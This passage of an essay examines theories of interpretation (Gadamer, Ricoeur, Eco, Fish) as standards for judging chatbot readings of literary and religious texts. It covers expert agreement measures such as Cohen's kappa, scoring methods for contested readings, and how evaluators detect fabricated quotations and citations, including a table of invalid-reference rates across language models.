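Skinner admitted that nobody can read an old text without expecting it to contain certain things, but he saw those expectations as a source of error. The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that understanding is impossible without them. He called them prejudices, meaning prejudgments, whether fair or unfair. Readers get them from their language, education and traditions, and no method lets a reader step outside all of these.

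Gadamer described understanding as a fusion of horizons. A reader's horizon is everything visible from where that reader stands, and it widens through contact with a text from another time. The text's meaning therefore always goes beyond what its author had in mind. He took law and preaching as models. A judge who interprets an old statute must decide what it requires in the present case, and a preacher must explain what a biblical passage asks of the people in the room. Gadamer thought that understanding a text always includes applying it in this way, so he did not treat application as a separate step after interpretation.

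Gadamer's theory is generous to religious traditions. The Christian reading of Isaiah 7:14 as a prophecy of Christ differs from what Isaiah's first hearers probably understood, but on his account that difference doesn't make it wrong. An evaluator who followed Gadamer could still mark some readings wrong. He insisted that readers must be ready for a text to surprise them, so a reader who clings to an expectation that passage after passage fails to support has not understood the text. The evaluator could also fault a chatbot for presenting one tradition's reading as neutral, because that hides the standpoint that shaped the reading.

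Hirsch thought that Gadamer's view left interpretation without a standard. If meaning shifts with each reader's situation, he argued, two readers who disagree have no common object to be right or wrong about. A defender of Gadamer can reply that Gadamer was describing what happens whenever people understand something, and that Hirsch's own interpreter also begins with a guess. This answers the charge that Gadamer lets readers believe whatever they like, but it is less helpful to an evaluator, who needs to know which expectations have distorted a reading. Gadamer mainly suggested that the passage of time often separates helpful prejudices from misleading ones, which doesn't help someone who has to grade a chatbot's answer now.

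The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur tried to combine Gadamer's insight with Hirsch's testing. In *Interpretation Theory* (1976), he agreed that a written text becomes independent of its author's intention, so readers have to guess at its meaning. But he thought they could then argue for their guesses. He called this validation, which shows only that one reading is more probable than another given what we know, and distinguished it from verification, which would show that a reading is true. He compared validation to a court case, in which each side offers evidence and tries to weaken the other side's.

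Brian Caraher argues that the speaker of "A slumber" is confessing to a murder, though he also offers two gentler readings. His evidence begins with the first line, whose word order allows "my spirit sealed a slumber" as well as "a slumber sealed my spirit". In the first version, the speaker does the sealing and seems cold-blooded. An evaluator of Ricoeur's kind would not rule this reading out, because the grammar allows its starting point. But unusual word order is weak evidence for a killing, especially when a much more common reading explains the same line, so the evaluator could rank Caraher's murder reading low and give the reasons.

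Criticism has no judge to end an argument as a court does, so a sceptic can say that "more probable" only means "more convincing to people like me". Ricoeur accepted that critics may never agree. He replied that a text is a limited field of possible constructions, and that a critic can argue against some of them even if nobody has the authority to decide which is right.

### What the words can rule out

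In *Interpretation and Overinterpretation*, Umberto Eco (1990), the Italian novelist and theorist of signs, argued that even if no rules can identify the best interpretations, there is a rule for identifying bad ones. He took the idea from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a theory but never prove one. In Eco's extreme example, Jack the Ripper explains that he was acting on his interpretation of Luke's Gospel, and even critics who give readers great freedom would call that interpretation preposterous. One such case is enough to show that interpretation has some public standards.

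His main example was more scholarly. Gabriele Rossetti, a nineteenth-century Italian writer in England, believed that Dante had secretly been a Freemason, a Templar and a Rosicrucian. The Rosicrucians claimed to be a brotherhood with hidden wisdom. Rossetti described their emblem as a rose with a cross inside it, above a pelican that feeds its young with flesh from its own breast. He set out to find this emblem in the *Divine Comedy*.

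The first difficulty is the dates. Dante died in 1321, but no document accepted by serious scholars shows evidence of Rosicrucian ideas before the early seventeenth century, or of lodges of symbolic Freemasonry before the early eighteenth. If the emblem did resemble something in Dante, the simplest explanation would be that later societies borrowed it from him.

Rossetti has more trouble with the poem itself. By Eco's count, the Italian word for "rose" appears eight times in the singular and three in the plural, and the word for "cross" seventeen times, but the two words never appear together. The pelican appears once, without a rose. Rossetti looked for another pelican and settled on a bird in canto 23 of the *Paradiso* that waits for dawn so it can find food for its young. Eco replied that this bird can't be the pelican of the legend, which wouldn't need to look for food because it feeds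 its young from its own body.

A simpler explanation covers everything Rossetti found. Medieval Christians used the pelican as a symbol of Christ and the rose as a symbol of beauty, so a reader could expect to find both, along with the cross, in a long Christian poem. Eco called this the test of economy. A detail is evidence for a hidden meaning only if nothing simpler explains it, it points to one cause or a few, and it fits the other evidence. Eco did not object to hidden meanings as such. Dante wrote that his poetry had a sense beneath the literal one, and Eco thought that interpreters like Rossetti had probably stumbled on the truth in many places.

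Eco's second test comes from Augustine, who advised readers of scripture to check an interpretation of one passage against the rest of the text. A reader may accept the interpretation if another passage confirms it and must reject it if another passage contradicts it. Eco tried this on Jorge Luis Borges's joking suggestion to read *The Imitation of Christ*, a medieval book of devotion, as if the French novelist Céline had written it. A few sentences worked surprisingly well that way, but most of the book did not. All of it made sense when read as a work of medieval Christianity.

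Many readings pass these tests. Geoffrey Hartman, a critic at Yale, heard other words behind the last lines of "A slumber": "die" and "urn" in "diurnal", an old pronunciation of "corpse" in "course", "grave" in the idea of gravitation, and "tears" in "trees", which he called an anagram. Eco pointed out that "gravitation" is not in the poem and that "trees" is not an anagram of "tears". Yet he found the reading charming and did not reject it, since a poem about a death can well evoke graves and weeping. An evaluator could likewise mark the anagram as an error without rejecting the interpretation.

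Eco distinguished interpreting a text from using it. A comedian may use Wordsworth's line "A poet could not but be gay" however he likes, but anyone who claims to interpret it has to know that "gay" had no sexual connotation in Wordsworth's day. Eco said that readers could learn this from the history of the language without guessing at the poet's thoughts. They would be looking for the "intention of the text", which he placed between the author's intention and the reader's.

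This is the weakest part of his theory. Eco admitted that the intention of a text is a reader's conjecture, and that the reader tests this conjecture against a text it has helped to shape, which is the hermeneutic circle again. His coherence test is also hard to reconcile with Skinner's warning about authors who contradict themselves, since an evaluator who assumed that Locke was always consistent would reject a correct account of what the young Locke wrote. Eco's best reply is the Rossetti case, because counting pelicans requires no theory about Dante's intentions and gives the same result for a Freemason and his opponent.

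### Who decides what is acceptable?

The American critic Stanley Fish denied that the words of a text can do even this much. His *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable?* starts from a quarrel about William Blake's poem "The Tyger". Kathleen Raine argued that the tiger is evil. She cited the "forests of the night" in the second line, on the grounds that Blake always used the word "forest" for the fallen world. Hirsch thought that Blake was celebrating "the holiness of tigerness", and cited the same word because it suggested to him tall, straight forms and an orderly world. Raine wrote that her answer was "beyond all possible doubt", and Hirsch wrote that there could be "no doubt" of his.

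Fish concluded that the word can't settle the dispute, because each critic already reads it in the light of an interpretation. The community of readers limits interpretation. At any time, the literary profession authorises a finite number of ways to read, and its members learn them as they learn any trade. One of Fish's students said that she could succeed in any course by finding a conflict between nature and culture in the assigned text. Fish added that she could not have argued that her Aunt Tilly's ghost had inspired the text.

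The critic Norman Holland had proposed what he considered an obvious limit on interpretation. William Faulkner's story "A Rose for Emily", set in a town in the American South, contains a tableau of Emily and her father in a doorway. Holland wrote that a reader who thought the scene described an "Eskimo", an outdated word for the Inuit and related peoples, would not be responding to the story at all. Fish agreed that no critic would accept this reading, but he argued that they would reject it because nobody had yet developed a way of producing it, not because the text excluded it. If someone found a letter in which Faulkner confided that he had always believed himself to be an Eskimo changeling, Fish said, critics would soon find Arctic allusions throughout his work.

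An evaluator who followed Fish would mark an answer wrong if no present community of competent readers would accept it. The evaluator could investigate this by asking such readers, although measured agreement among experts varies. The evaluator would also have to specify which community, because Fish recognised smaller communities inside the profession, and one journal's editors may object to work that another's like. The choice matters even more in theology, where a Calvinist faculty could reject a reading of the Eucharist that a Catholic one requires.

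If a reading is acceptable because the profession accepts it, it is hard to explain how the whole profession could have misread something. Fish answered that critics overturn an accepted reading by persuading their colleagues, using methods the profession already recognises. This describes quite well how opinions change, but it doesn't rule out that the winning critics were closer to the truth than the losing ones.

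His own example also helps his opponents. The imaginary letter would change critics' minds because it would be evidence about Faulkner, which is what Hirsch would have asked for. If critics learned that a chatbot had invented the letter, they would drop the Eskimo reading.

### Where the positions part

The three cases show how the positions differ. Hirsch, Eco and Fish gave some of the verdicts below themselves, and the others follow from each position's principles.

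| Position | Brooks and Bateson on "A slumber" | Rossetti's Rosicrucian Dante | The "Eskimo" Faulkner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirsch | At most one is right, probably Bateson | Very improbable, given what Dante could have meant | Improbable without new evidence about Faulkner |
| Wimsatt and Beardsley | Only the words and their public senses can decide | Wrong, because the words don't support it | Wrong, even if a private letter favours it |
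| Skinner | Depends on what Wordsworth could have meant for readers of his time | Wrong, because the movements came later | Wrong unless Faulkner could have meant it |
| Gadamer | Each may be a real understanding | Wrong, because it forces an expectation on the poem | Wrong for the same reason |
| Ricoeur | Both are arguable and neither is final | Loses to the ordinary Christian reading | Nobody has made a case for it |
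| Eco | The words rule out neither | The words and dates rule it out | Nothing in the story supports it |
| Fish | Critics accept both | Dante scholars reject it | Critics reject it for now |

The verdicts in the Rossetti and Faulkner columns are nearly unanimous, although the reasons differ. The disagreement is mostly about Wordsworth, where both readings fit the words and the evidence about the poet is incomplete. A letter in which Wordsworth explained the ending would widen it. Hirsch would treat the letter as strong evidence, Wimsatt and Beardsley would set it aside, and Fish would wait to see what critics did with it. An LLM judge told to mark "incorrect interpretations" therefore applies a theory of interpretation, even if the people who wrote the instructions never chose one.

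To use a text in a benchmark, someone has to know which reading is correct, so whether the text has only one correct reading matters less to an evaluator than it might seem. Hirsch believed that a text has one correct reading, even if it is ambiguous. If Henry James meant *The Turn of the Screw* to be undecidable, then "undecidable" is the correct reading. The theorist Louise Rosenblatt believed that a text can have several correct readings. But Nagao points out that even for Hirsch every definitive reading is provisional, since new evidence or a new rival reading may overturn it. In a case like "A slumber", Hirsch didn't claim to be certain which reading was correct.

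An invented quotation is a much easier case. Suppose a chatbot defends Bateson by quoting a ninth line of the poem, in which Lucy lives on in the leaves. Hirsch and Skinner could reject the line because Wordsworth never wrote it, and Wimsatt and Beardsley because it isn't part of the public poem. For Eco, it fails the same test as Rossetti's missing rose. Ricoeur could not accept it as evidence, and Gadamer's reader could not learn from it because it isn't in the poem.

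Fish would have to put it differently, because he thought communities of readers also decide what counts as the text. He could imagine a community that didn't mind invented lines, but the critics he wrote about object to them. Even Raine and Hirsch, who agreed on almost nothing about Blake's tiger, agreed that the word "forests" is in the second line.

The evaluator still has to name the edition used to check a quotation. Wordsworth's poem as published in 1800 has "seem'd" and little punctuation, while the 1850 text has "seemed" and several more commas and semicolons. A chatbot that quotes either version accurately has invented nothing, but a program that checks the quotation against the other version could report an error.

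## How much do experts agree, and what should an evaluator do when they do not?

An evaluator who wants to know which readings competent readers accept can ask several of them to mark the same chatbot answers separately. The simplest measure of their agreement is the percentage of identical verdicts, but two people who marked at random would also agree on many answers. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

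κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same proportion of each verdict but assigned them to cases at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

Suppose two scholars of Augustine each decide whether his texts can bear 100 readings that a chatbot has proposed:

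| | Scholar B accepts | Scholar B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar A accepts | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Scholar A rejects | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 80 readings, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. Each accepts 60%, so by chance both would accept 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the readings and both would reject 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. That makes *p*ₑ 0.52, and kappa is 0.28/0.48, or about 0.58.

If each scholar instead accepts 90 readings, but they never reject the same one, they still agree on 80, all of them acceptances. Chance agreement rises to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and kappa falls to about −0.11. A low kappa can therefore come from a set of cases that mostly get the same verdict. One widely used scale calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but its inventors gave no evidence for those boundaries. For more than two raters, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha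 and interpret it in much the same way.

### Why agreement can mislead

Raters may agree because their instructions leave them no choice. The guidelines for one annotation project in 2002 told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so they had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington based on a sentence that said she had come somewhere else to get away from the city. Aroyo and Welty (2015) use this example in *Truth Is a Lie* to argue that stricter guidelines remove disagreement without improving the annotations. An evaluator in theology could likewise get perfect agreement (a kappa of 1) by telling every marker to follow the same catechism.

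Raters may also agree simply because they think alike. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Three of them agreed closely, with pairwise kappas of up to 0.803, while the other two agreed less with the rest. Agreement on a batch of texts depended mainly on who had annotated it, not on its topic. If the researchers had hired only the first three, the task would have looked much more reliable.

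Discussion can also produce agreement. In *Argumentation in Waltz's "Emerging Structure of International Politics"* (2024), two experts coded an essay by the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz and disagreed on 159 judgments, or 25%, about one feature of the text. They later reached consensus on every case. But where they had differed because one had less practice with the coding scheme, they adopted the more practised coder's view, so the final labels partly reflect that coder's greater experience with the scheme.

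*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) points out that even independent readers can all settle on one reading of a text that allows several. Before Sykes Davies, for example, critics of "A slumber did my spirit seal" assumed that the poem was about a dead girl.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. *A Decomposition-Based Approach for Evaluating and Analyzing Inter-Annotator Disagreement* (2022) reports an average kappa of 0.70 among annotators who marked which passages belong to a narrative's plot. The paper treats this as notable disagreement, although 0.70 counts as substantial agreement on the usual scale. Some of the differences arose because the instructions lacked a rule, and a better definition could remove them. Others depended on how an annotator understood a particular word, such as "rebranding" in a sentence about a company's history,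 and no general rule would settle those.

### Is disagreement noise?

Computer scientists have usually treated disagreement between annotators as noise to average away. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, call this habit a "consensus trap".

Aroyo and Welty made an early case against it. They asked medical experts and paid online workers which relation, such as "causes" or "treats", a sentence expressed between two medical terms. The experts agreed on only 30% of the sentences. With 30 workers per sentence, the workers' choices included 91% of the experts' annotations, and their most popular choice matched the experts' in 95% of the cases where the experts agreed. Overall, the workers were 81% accurate and the experts 79%.

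Some of the experts' mistakes came from relying on what they already knew. One sentence said only that a physician had identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts marked it as saying that haemophilia causes the disease, because they knew that it does. The workers read the sentence more literally and marked no relation. The experts had judged whether the claim was true, when the question was whether the sentence supported it. A theologian who is certain of a doctrine can similarly find it in a verse that does not support it.

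Aroyo and Welty proposed keeping all the votes for a sentence instead of choosing a single answer. In their data, all 13 votes on one sentence went to "symptom", while 12 votes on another were spread over five options, which suggests that the second sentence is unclear. They also claimed that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus. Their experiments don't show that, since whether haemophilia damages joints does not depend on how anyone reads a sentence about it.

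If disagreement were only noise, many ratings of the same item should cluster around a single answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), tested this on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. They asked 50 raters to judge each pair of statements on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

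For each pair, they fitted a single bell curve and a mixture that could contain several curves to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. In 20% of the pairs, the mixture contained a second group of judgments with more than a fifth of the total weight. Raters disagreed, for instance, about whether swatting something has to be forceful. Most pairs had a single centre, however, which counts against Aroyo and Welty's statement that every example has more than one truth.

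Raters disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 when they saw single words, 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with whole paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory, since longer texts also tire people. But it gives an evaluator little reason to expect markers to agree once they have read the whole chapter.

Some disagreement is still error. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate errors from legitimate differences in judgment. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

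In one pair, the text described people who made little effort to convert local inhabitants in Asia, despite the Jesuit presence there, while the statement said that the Jesuit presence had helped to convert them. All four annotators called this a contradiction, but one also marked the statement as following from the text and gave an irrelevant explanation about a speaker who does not understand. In the second round, all four rejected that explanation, including the annotator who had written it.

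By this standard, 37.6% of the pairs had at least one wrong label. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after removing labels whose explanations the annotators rejected on reviewing their own work, and to 0.69 when their colleagues judged the explanations instead. The colleagues' check raises agreement partly by design, because it removes labels whose explanations most of the others reject. On a panel of three Catholics and one Calvinist, it could remove the Calvinist's view of the Eucharist if the Catholics judged whether they agreed with his explanation instead of whether it made sense. Asking people to review their own explanations carries less of this risk, and many pairs still had more than one valid label afterwards.

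*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyses the same data to separate the difficulty of an item from lasting differences between annotators. This distinction is useful in the humanities, where a damaged line in a manuscript is hard for every scholar to read, while a scholar who distrusts allegory will disagree with colleagues about many texts.

### Scholars of texts and philosophers

Researchers have seldom measured agreement among scholars of texts. *On the Feasibility of Automated Detection of Allusive Text Reuse* (2019) calls such studies surprisingly rare in work on literary borrowing. It reports low agreement about where biblical allusions begin and end in the works of Bernard of Clairvaux, a twelfth-century abbot who alluded to the Bible constantly.

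*Retrieving Biblical Intertextual References in Karen Blixen's Seven Gothic Tales* (2026) tested whether language models could find the biblical passages behind phrases in stories by Blixen, a Danish writer, and took its reference answers from a scholarly commentary. A literary scholar then reviewed 30 of the answers that had counted as errors and judged seven of them relevant. This shows that a careful commentary can leave out connections that another specialist would accept. The researchers picked those 30 answers deliberately, so the 23% judged relevant isn't an estimate for all the errors.

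Foster's *Who Wrote 2 Thessalonians?* reports a poll of biblical scholars at the 2011 British New Testament Conference on which letters Paul wrote. For 2 Thessalonians, 63 said Paul wrote it, 13 said he did not and 35 were undecided. A benchmark that stored only the most popular answer would list "Paul wrote it" and wouldn't show that almost a third of the respondents were unsure. Foster said the poll was not rigorous, since people chose whether to return the form.

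The wording of such a question also matters. A man called Tertius wrote down the Letter to the Romans and greets its readers in chapter 16, as The Sacred Page's *Pauline Studies* (2024) points out, yet no scholar denies that Paul was its author. The question is how involved Paul was, so two scholars could give different answers about a letter while agreeing on what probably happened. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) recommends rewriting an ambiguous statement as several clear ones and judging each separately. A poll could ask whether Paul dictated the letter, approved it or had no part in it.

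The largest figures are for philosophy. For the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed it. These are some of the results, counting everyone who accepted or leaned toward a view:

| Question | Most popular answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | It is compatible with determinism, 59.2% | It exists but is incompatible with determinism, 18.8%; it doesn't exist, 11.2% |
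| God | Atheism, 66.9% | Theism, 18.9% |
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics, 37.0% | Deontology (duties), 32.1%; consequentialism (results), 30.6% |
| Hume's view | Naturalist, 54.9% | Sceptic, 36.5% |
| Kant's view | One world, 45.4% | Two worlds, 34.9% |

The question about Kant is whether he thought that things as we experience them and things as they are in themselves are the same things. This is a question of attribution, and philosophers are more divided on it than on whether God exists. But the respondents were philosophers in general, so Kant specialists might divide differently.

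The Point's *where the light is better* criticises the survey with an old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp, where the light is better, instead of where he dropped them. Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge a related limit. They left out questions from non-Western traditions because they couldn't find any that suited multiple choice and were familiar to enough of their respondents. About 80% of the respondents identified with analytic philosophy, the style that dominates English-speaking departments.

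### Four ways to score one answer

Suppose an evaluator asks ten theologians what Jesus meant at the Last Supper when he said "This is my body". Six are Catholics, who say that the bread becomes his body. Three are Lutherans, who say that his body is truly present with the bread, which remains bread. One is a Baptist, who says that the bread represents his body. A user asks a chatbot the same question, and it replies, "He meant that his body is truly present with the bread, which remains bread."

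| Method | What the benchmark stores | Verdict on the chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The Catholic reading | Wrong, 0 |
| Soft label | Catholic 0.6, Lutheran 0.3, Baptist 0.1 | Partly right, 0.3 |
| Separate references | One reading for each church | Right about Lutheran teaching, wrong about Catholic or Baptist teaching |
| Contested | All three readings, marked as disputed | A recognised reading, wrongly presented as settled |

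Majority voting is the simplest method, but it discards four of the ten opinions. According to *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), majority voting forces a consensus and hides real ambiguity in the data.

A soft label keeps each reading's share of the panel. To score an answer against it, the evaluator can add up the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, which gives the Manhattan distance. The chatbot's answer gives the Lutheran reading a share of 1, so the distance is |0 − 0.6| + |1 − 0.3| + |0 − 0.1| = 1.4. The largest possible distance is 2, so the score is 1 − 1.4/2 = 0.3, which is the Lutherans' share of the panel. The Catholic reading would get 0.6, and an answer that reported the panel's exact split would get 1.

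The Baptist reading would get only 0.1 and a reading the chatbot made up would get 0, so soft labels barely separate a real minority view from an invented one. The mixture also doesn't match what any one person believes. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) calls pooled labels "a statistical compromise", detached from how any individual annotator reads the text.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that scored 15 teams on predicting human judgments of sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. In one task, the teams predicted how the annotators' votes would be distributed (soft labels), and in the other, they predicted what each annotator would choose. On irony, the best system's average Manhattan distance from the real distribution was 0.422, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that always predicted the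 most common distribution. Individual choices were harder to predict, and only the winning team did significantly better than always guessing the most common label, with an error rate of 0.289 compared with 0.316.

The three systems that best predicted the distribution of judgments all predicted each annotator's judgments first and then combined them. The overall winner gained a lot from an annotator's earlier judgments and almost nothing from their demographic details. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show how well these systems would predict a new annotator's judgments. The results still give evaluators a reason to record who gave each verdict, since that information can't be recovered from the totals.

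An evaluator can keep a separate reference for each school. This works well when the user names a school, because the question is then about what that school holds. If the user asks only what Jesus meant, the evaluator has no basis for choosing one church's reference over another's, so it is better to record the reading as contested. A good answer would then name the main readings and who holds them, and could also defend one. This method takes the most work because someone has to decide which readings belong on the list, and an evaluator who includes every published reading can hardly mark anything wrong.

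Suppose the evaluator had invited six Lutherans and three Catholics. The majority verdict on the chatbot's answer would change from wrong to right, and its soft-label score would double to 0.6, although neither the Last Supper nor the answer had changed. The verdicts from separate references and from the contested label would stay the same, so those two methods are safer for disputes between traditions. Soft labels suit claims about opinion, such as "most New Testament scholars think that Paul wrote this letter", as long as the panel represents those scholars. Even then, ten people are too few. Six votes out of ten from a random panel would be compatible with true support anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

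### Popularity and truth

One objection to counting expert opinions is that experts can be wrong together. For example, in the PhilPapers surveys, the leading view of aesthetic value at a comparable set of departments changed from objective in 2009 to subjective in 2020. In the wider 2020 group, the objective view still led, by 43.5% to 40.6%. A benchmark that stored the leading view as correct would have reversed its answer between 2009 and 2020 if its designers counted only the comparable departments, but not if they used the wider group for 2020.

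Votes can be evidence of truth under certain conditions. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority is more reliable than its members if they judge independently and each is right more than half the time. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time. Theologians who trained at the same seminary don't judge independently, and on a disputed doctrine nobody can measure how often each is right without already knowing the answer. Bourget and Chalmers say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, and they present their results mainly as sociology.

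The objection is decisive against a benchmark that treats the majority reading as correct. It is much weaker against one that records "six of these ten theologians held this reading", because that count is true whichever reading is right. A user may also want to know how common a view is. A chatbot that presents a lone scholar's theory as the standard one has made a factual error, even if the theory later proves right.

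### Who counts as an expert?

Benchmark designers often choose experts by academic training. *KRISTEVA* (2025), a test of close reading, sets the level at that of a graduate student in literary criticism at a major research institution. It acknowledges that close reading often draws on several disciplines and that its annotators' backgrounds may have affected their judgments. Aroyo and Welty judged their online workers partly by behaviour, classing as low quality those who consistently disagreed with the crowd and generally agreed with nobody else. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but on the panel of ten theologians it could also remove the Baptist for holding a minority view.

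Religious traditions have their own rules about who may speak for them. The Catholic Church assigns authoritative teaching to the pope and bishops. If a poll found that seven of ten Catholic theologians rejected a doctrine that a council had defined, "the Catholic Church teaches this doctrine" would still be true, but an evaluator who relied on the poll would mark it false. Baptist congregations govern themselves, so no office or document has comparable authority to settle what Baptists teach. An evaluator would have to say which confession or association a reference answer comes from.

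The right expert also depends on the claim. An atheist historian may know better than most priests what the Council of Trent decreed about the Eucharist in 1551. Some believers would say an outsider can't fully understand the teaching, but they can still check the historian's quotations. If the question is how a rabbi should rule today, knowledge of the texts is not enough, because the person must also have the standing to rule within the tradition.

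Rabbinic Judaism had its own way to record disagreement long before soft labels. The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from around the year 200, gives reasons for preserving the opinions of single rabbis when the law follows the majority. One is that a later court may agree with the single rabbi and rely on his opinion. Rabbi Judah's reason is that if someone claims to have received a rejected view as tradition, others can tell him whose opinion he heard.

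## How are fabricated citations and quotations found?

Evaluators look for fabricated citations by following each reference to its source. For example, a chatbot might write that Tertullian, a Christian author in Roman Carthage around the year 200, rejected reason in matters of faith. It might quote him as writing "I believe because it is absurd" and cite chapter 5 of *On the Flesh of Christ*.

The evaluator first resolves the reference by finding the one place it points to. For a recent article, a DOI, the permanent number a publisher registers for each article, may be enough. For an ancient work, the evaluator needs a title and a chapter. The evaluator then checks that the author and title match, because a working DOI can lead to a different article and many ancient works circulated under the wrong name. A citation to chapter 5 of Tertullian's *On the Flesh of Christ* passes both checks,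 since the work exists, has a chapter 5, and was written by Tertullian.

The evaluator then has to search the work itself for the quoted words. Tertullian's Latin in chapter 5 is *credibile est, quia ineptum est*, "it is credible because it is absurd". Later writers changed this to "I believe because it is absurd", so the quotation does not match the text. A web search could miss the error because many pages repeat the misquotation.

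The last step is to read the passage. Tertullian is writing about the death of God's Son, and many scholars deny that he meant the remark as a general rule about faith. So even with the wording corrected, the passage might not support the claim it is cited for.

Many citations are too vague to even begin checking. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found that AI answers commonly quoted a hadith without its book or number, or wrote "scholars have said" without naming any. These omissions were considerably more common than outright fabrication. If an evaluator counts only the citations that fail a check, a model can score better by being vague, because a citation that identifies no specific source can't fail.

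### Exact and fuzzy matching

An exact match requires two strings of text to be identical, usually after the program has removed punctuation and capital letters. A fuzzy match allows some differences. Many programs count them with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. A common way to turn the distance *d* into a score is

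*s* = 1 − *d*/*L*

where *L* is the length of the longer string.

In the King James Bible, Exodus 20:14 reads "Thou shalt not commit adultery", which has 30 characters including spaces. The English Standard Version has "You shall not commit adultery". A program turns the first into the second by deleting the *t* of "thou", changing its *h* to *y*, and changing the last letter of "shalt" to *l*. The distance is 3, so the score is 1 − 3/30 = 0.90.

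In 1631, London printers left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery, in an edition known as the Wicked Bible. Omitting the word and its space gives a distance of 4 and a score of 0.87. A faithful modern translation gets nearly the same score, even though the 1631 version reverses the commandment's meaning. In a verse of 100 characters, losing "not" would still leave a score of 0.96. Yet two respected translations of the same phrase in Psalm 23, "I shall not want" and "I lack nothing", share only the word "I".

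No similarity threshold can separate good quotations from bad ones in cases like these, so fuzzy matching is more useful for finding the passage the chatbot probably meant. The evaluator can then require an exact match with the translation the chatbot named, or with any published translation if it named none.

Differences in numbering also cause programs to flag correct references. The commandment against adultery is the seventh for Jews and most Protestants but the sixth for Catholics and Lutherans, and some Jewish editions print it in Exodus 20:13 instead of 20:14. Hadith numbers differ between editions of the same collection, and scholars cite Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* by the page numbers of two editions, from 1781 and 1787. A program needs conversion tables for all of these to avoid false alarms.

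Revisions do too, and they can change more than spelling and punctuation. In the copy of "A slumber did my spirit seal" that Coleridge made in 1799, Lucy is "Mov'd round in Earth's diurnal course", where the printed poem has "Roll'd round".

Older authors often quoted from memory or from versions that have since fallen out of use. The Gospel of Matthew credits Jeremiah with a prophecy about thirty pieces of silver that is much closer to a passage in Zechariah. Augustine often quoted Latin translations older than the one that became standard. If a chatbot quotes Augustine quoting a psalm, the evaluator should compare the whole passage with Augustine's text and not count it as an error if his version of the psalm differs from the standard translation.

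If a chatbot puts its own summary of a passage in quotation marks, the quotation is wrong even if the summary is fair. A paraphrase without quotation marks can't be checked by matching its wording against the source, so someone has to read the passage.

### How often models invent references

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) automated the search for invented references. Their program looks up each title in a computer science index and Google Scholar, then on the open web, and accepts the reference if the best match scores above 0.9. Only 0.4% of references from real papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of those that language models generated. The program ignores authors, dates and page numbers when it classifies a reference, so it checks little more than whether a work with that title exists.

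Researchers asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and checked the results with a program. It could read 331,809 of the references and rejected 50.3% of those. When the researchers checked samples by hand, all 400 accepted references were valid, and 392 of 400 rejected ones were invalid.

| Model | All references, % invalid | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
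| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2 | 14.7 | 13.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8 | 21.4 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.5 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 41.9 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8 | 44.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 42.5 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5 | 59.7 | 59.3 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 71.9 | 75.8 | 68.1 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 (ByteDance Seed) | 78.6 | 75.8 | 94.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0 | 80.3 | 79.7 |
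| Phi-4 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Hunyuan A13B | 94.9 | 95.3 | 94.6 |

Switching on online search together with step-by-step reasoning made little difference to most models and seems to have made GPT-5 worse. But the researchers used every model through another company's interface, which may not have offered the search tools that ordinary users get, so the figures are weak evidence about what ChatGPT does when it searches.

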